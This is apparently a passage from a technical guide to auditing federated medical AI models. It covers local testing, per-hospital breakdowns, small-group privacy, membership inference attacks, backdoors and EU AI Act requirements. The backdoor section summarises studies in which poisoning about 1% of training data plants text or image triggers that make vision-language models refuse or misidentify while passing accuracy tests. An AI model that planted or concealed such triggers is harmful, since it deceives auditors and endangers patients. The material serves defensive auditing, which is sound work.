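An auditor can run the model on a probe set, or ask each hospital to test it on its own patients and report the results. With a probe set, the auditor can blank a report, rerun the test and look at every wrong answer, but the patients come from elsewhere. Peng and colleagues point out that a multimodal federation lacks access to the full joint distribution of its modalities, which includes how often each kind of X-ray goes with each kind of report. The auditor can match the probe patients to each hospital's ages and diagnoses, but the only guide to these combinations is hospital A's 200 pairs.

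Local tests use the relevant patients, and they are the only way to test a model whose prediction layer never leaves the hospital. But a hospital might define pneumonia differently, include patients the model trained on, or invent its results. Zero-knowledge proofs or protected hardware could in principle rule out invented results. As a simpler check, the auditor could add 20 public records to every local test. If all the hospitals use the same model, their outputs on these records should match the auditor's. A mismatch would reveal that a hospital uses a different version of the model or prepares the images differently, but a match would not confirm the hospital's figures for its own patients.

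### An average that hides a failing hospital

Suppose the federation requires the model to detect at least 80% of pneumonia cases, and the hospitals test it on 200 new patients who have the disease.

| Records tested | Patients | Detected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, X-ray and report | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Hospital B, X-ray only | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| Hospital C, report only | 100 | 93 | 93% |
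| All three hospitals | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| Hospital A again, report blanked | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Hospital A again, X-ray blanked | 40 | 37 | 93% |

The model passes with 85% of pneumonia cases detected overall, although it misses more than a third of the cases at hospital B. The hospitals also need the same table for patients without pneumonia, because a model that diagnosed everyone with pneumonia would detect every case.

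The breakdown by hospital shows the failure but not its cause. Only B's patients have an X-ray and no report, so the model may be weak without reports, or it may be weak on B's scanner or B's kind of patient. Hospital A can help tell which by blanking its own reports. Its detection rate then falls to 65%, the same as B's, which suggests that the missing reports are the cause. If the rate had stayed near 95%, B's scanner or patients would be the more likely cause. For a fair comparison, hospital A has to blank its reports the same way the system handles B's missing ones.

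A hospital's own average can also hide a failure. Suppose instead that four of A's 40 patients had no X-ray, and the two cases the model missed were both among those four. The model would then detect only 50% of cases without an X-ray, even though its overall detection rate at A was 95%.

Some models fill such gaps with estimated features. According to *Probabilistic Feature Imputation and Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Federated Aggregation*, existing methods don't measure how reliable the estimates are. The method it proposes attaches an uncertainty to each estimated feature and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. In the hardest of its chest X-ray tests, this improved AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, by 5.36%. An auditor of such a model should also check that it makes more mistakes on records it marks as uncertain, since otherwise the uncertainty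 is no use as a warning.

### How small a group a hospital can report

Two detections among four patients are very weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's formula) for the true detection rate is 15% to 85%. For hospital B's 39 out of 60, the interval is 52% to 76%, so B probably didn't fall short of 80% by chance. More detailed breakdowns leave too few patients in each group. For example, splitting the 200 cases by hospital, sex and four age bands gives 24 groups of about eight patients each.

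Small groups also threaten privacy, because someone who knows one of the four patients may learn that person's result. Leaving the group out of the report isn't enough. If hospital A publishes 38 out of 40 overall and 36 out of 36 for patients with both modalities, any reader can subtract to get the omitted group's result, two out of four. Hospital A would have to withhold a second number too.

Alternatively, the hospital can add noise, as it could for its modality scores. If the group sizes are public, a count of detections needs noise with an average size of 1 for $\varepsilon=1$. That much noise typically moves the detection rate by 25 percentage points in a group of four, but by less than 2 points in a group of 60.

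Many hospitals could instead use secure aggregation to add up their counts for patients without X-rays. The larger group gives a more reliable rate, but the combined rate can't show whether one hospital does worse than the rest. Hospital A also enlarged its group, from four patients to 40, by blanking X-rays. But patients who really lack an X-ray may differ from those whose X-rays were blanked, for example because they were too ill to reach the scanner.

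### Finding out who was in the training data

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference as determining whether a specific record belongs to a target client's training set. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained only on intensive-care patients, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they were in intensive care.

The simplest attack works because models usually fit their training records better than new ones. Suppose the pneumonia model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of about 0.98 for patients it trained on and 0.80 for similar new patients. An attacker who knows a patient's record and diagnosis could guess that the patient was in the training data if this probability is above 0.95.

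A privacy audit runs such an attack on people whose membership is known and counts the right and wrong guesses. If training was $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private, the definition given earlier limits every possible attack:

$$\text{share of members flagged}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{share of non-members flagged}+\delta$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members. If the audit flags 30% of members at that error rate, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the claimed $\varepsilon$ must be wrong, because that result requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 30$, or about 3.4. If the audit flags only 2%, the result is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, since a better attack might flag more.

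The auditor can't run the attack with a public probe set alone, because the set contains no training records, so each hospital has to run the attack itself or help the auditor run it. The hospital also needs a fair comparison group. If it compares patients from its training years with patients it saw after buying a new scanner, the attack may succeed by detecting the change of scanner. The hospital can avoid this by setting aside some patients at random before training.

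An attack's average success rate can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies 10 of 500 members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 490 and for 500 non-members. It is right only 50.5% of the time, which looks harmless, but it has revealed that ten patients were in the training data. A hospital should report how many members the attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no non-members.

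### Attacks on one modality at a time

*The Hidden Risk* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that unequal contributions from the modalities make multimodal federated models more vulnerable to membership inference. Earlier attacks treated all the model's parameters as a single block, but attacking only the modality that contributes most was about as accurate and took less computation. If the pneumonia model relies mainly on reports, an attacker might be able to ignore the image encoder.

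Ma and colleagues also found that different modalities expose different members. Suppose hospital A tests 100 patients from its training data and 100 others. Attacks through the X-rays and through the reports each find 30 of the members, but only 10 are on both lists. Together the attacks expose 50 members, 20 more than either finds alone. If each attack also wrongly flags five non-members, the combination could wrongly flag up to ten, so the hospital has to compare the separate and combined attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

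The paper's attack uses the difference in performance between modalities to choose which modality to attack and to adjust the result. It outperformed earlier attacks on three datasets. A hospital that tests only the complete model could therefore underestimate the risk, so it should also test each modality it holds.

Research on centrally trained models gives another reason for separate tests. In *Lost in Modality*, Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2025) applied attacks designed for text models to two families of vision-language models, with and without the image. Including the image helped the attacks only slightly when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and it masked the signs that an example had been in the training data when the distribution was different. An auditor who always supplied both modalities could miss a leak that an attacker would find with the text alone.

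Ma and colleagues consider multimodal models more vulnerable, and Tong and colleagues found that images sometimes reduce the signal. Both can be true, because multimodal training can make a model more vulnerable even if showing it an image during the attack doesn't help.

### Unequal leakage during training

Modalities can also leak different amounts through the updates, before there is a finished model to test. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in Multimodal Federated Learning with Information Theory*, argue that each modality needs its own level of protection, and that the level should take account of correlations between modalities. They assess the leakage with conditional mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about a second to someone who already knows a third. For an X-ray $X_1$, a report $X_2$ and an update $G$, the total leakage is

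$$I(X_1,X_2;G)=I(X_1;G)+I(X_2;G\mid X_1).$$

The last term is what the update reveals about the report to someone who already knows the X-ray.

Suppose half of the patients have a pacemaker, which appears in both the X-ray and the report, and the image encoder's update reveals whether a patient has one. The update then contains 1 bit of information about the X-ray and 1 bit about the report, but only 1 bit about the two together, because both reveal the same fact. Adding noise only to the report encoder's update would not hide the pacemaker, because the image encoder's update would still reveal it.

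Xiao and colleagues propose Sec-MMFL, which adjusts the protection to each modality's risk of leakage and tries to reduce what one modality reveals about another. They report more balanced protection with an acceptable trade-off. A membership test on the finished model would not measure this benefit, because gradient inversion targets the updates sent during training. In a vertical federation, leakage can continue after training. Peng and colleagues warn that the features the parties send for each prediction are vulnerable to inference and reconstruction attacks.

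### Hidden triggers

A model can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a particular trigger. The trigger might be a phrase in a report, a mark on an image or the two together. Ordinary patients' data don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can do well on every test of accuracy, including the breakdowns by hospital and modality.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested 12 kinds of attack on two vision-language models trained in one place. The hidden behaviours included refusing to answer and misidentifying an object. When the trigger involved text, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on most tasks with about 1% of the training examples altered. In most tests, the behaviour never appeared without the trigger. After the extra training, accuracy on questions about pictures fell by around 1.5 points, to about 75% for one model and 82% for the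 other. Captioning scores rose sharply, so the extra training itself probably explains much of both changes, and neither change would alert an auditor.

In *BadPromptFL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a small share of clients could also plant a hidden behaviour in a federated vision-language model, with a success rate above 90% and almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

When a trigger had one part in the text and another in the image, the models in *BackdoorVLM* typically learned to respond mainly to the text. An auditor who altered only the X-rays would probably miss such a trigger. Altering only the reports would miss triggers that are entirely in the image, some of which worked almost every time. The auditor therefore needs to vary each modality separately and then both together. Text may dominate less in the pneumonia model, a classifier with separate encoders, because it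 has not learned to follow written instructions as the benchmark's models had.

Even a thorough search can cover only a tiny part of the possible triggers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word phrases. Trying them all on a single X-ray would take about 32 years at 1,000 tests per second.

A clean result is still useful evidence about ordinary patients. If the model makes no serious errors on $n$ randomly chosen records, the auditor can be 95% confident that its rate of such errors on similar records is below

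$$1-0.05^{1/n},$$

which is about 1% for 300 records. This calculation doesn't apply to a trigger that someone chose in secret, because random patients are not a random sample of triggers. An auditor can rule out the triggers it tested, on the records it used, but can't conclude that the model has no backdoor.

The coloured patches that clients use as signals in Qin and colleagues' scheme are easier to check, because the auditor can ask for the patches and test whether each hospital's final copy of the model still responds to them.

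### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data and documentation behind high-risk AI systems. The pneumonia model would count as high-risk if medical-device law required an outside body to assess it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the published law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

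A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. The rules for medical devices could also become lighter, because the Commission has to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection and can replace some of the Act's requirements.

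*Recital 69*, in the European Commission's text, recognises technology, such as federated training, that brings the algorithm to the data and avoids copying raw records between parties, but it leaves the data governance requirements in place.

Those requirements are in *Article 10* of the European Commission's consolidated text. The provider, the organisation responsible for putting the system on the market or into use, must have suitable procedures covering where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what biases they may contain and what is missing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Datasets can meet these standards in combination, so hospital B's lack of reports is not automatically a violation.

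Someone still has to check whether the combination is adequate, and simple totals can mislead. Suppose 150 of the federation's patients are over 80, and 200 patients have both an X-ray and a report. If all the patients over 80 are at hospitals B and C, the model has never trained on a matched pair from that age group. The hospitals would have to count patients by age and modality together, which secure aggregation allows, subject to the same limits on small groups.

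Most of the required documentation can be produced while the records stay at the hospitals. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's text, requires a description of the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and of how the data were selected, labelled and cleaned. It also requires the expected accuracy both overall and for specific groups, so a single pooled figure would not be enough. The remaining requirements include an assessment of the technical measures that help users interpret the outputs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Each hospital could describe its own data and sign its own local tests.

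Tests for bias may need sensitive information, such as patients' ethnic origin. Article 4a, which the amendment added, lets providers and users of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also prevent other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data, and delete them afterwards. The ban on sharing favours testing at each hospital over sending patients' records to an auditor. It also makes small groups a legal concern, because a reported count could reveal one person's ethnic origin.

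Inspection is the hardest requirement for a federation to meet. The European Commission's text of *Article 74* requires providers to give the authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary for the authorities' work. A coordinator that has never held the patients' records can't provide this access alone. The article allows remote access with security safeguards, so the hospitals could agree in advance to let an authority examine the records where they are stored and check them against any commitments made before training.
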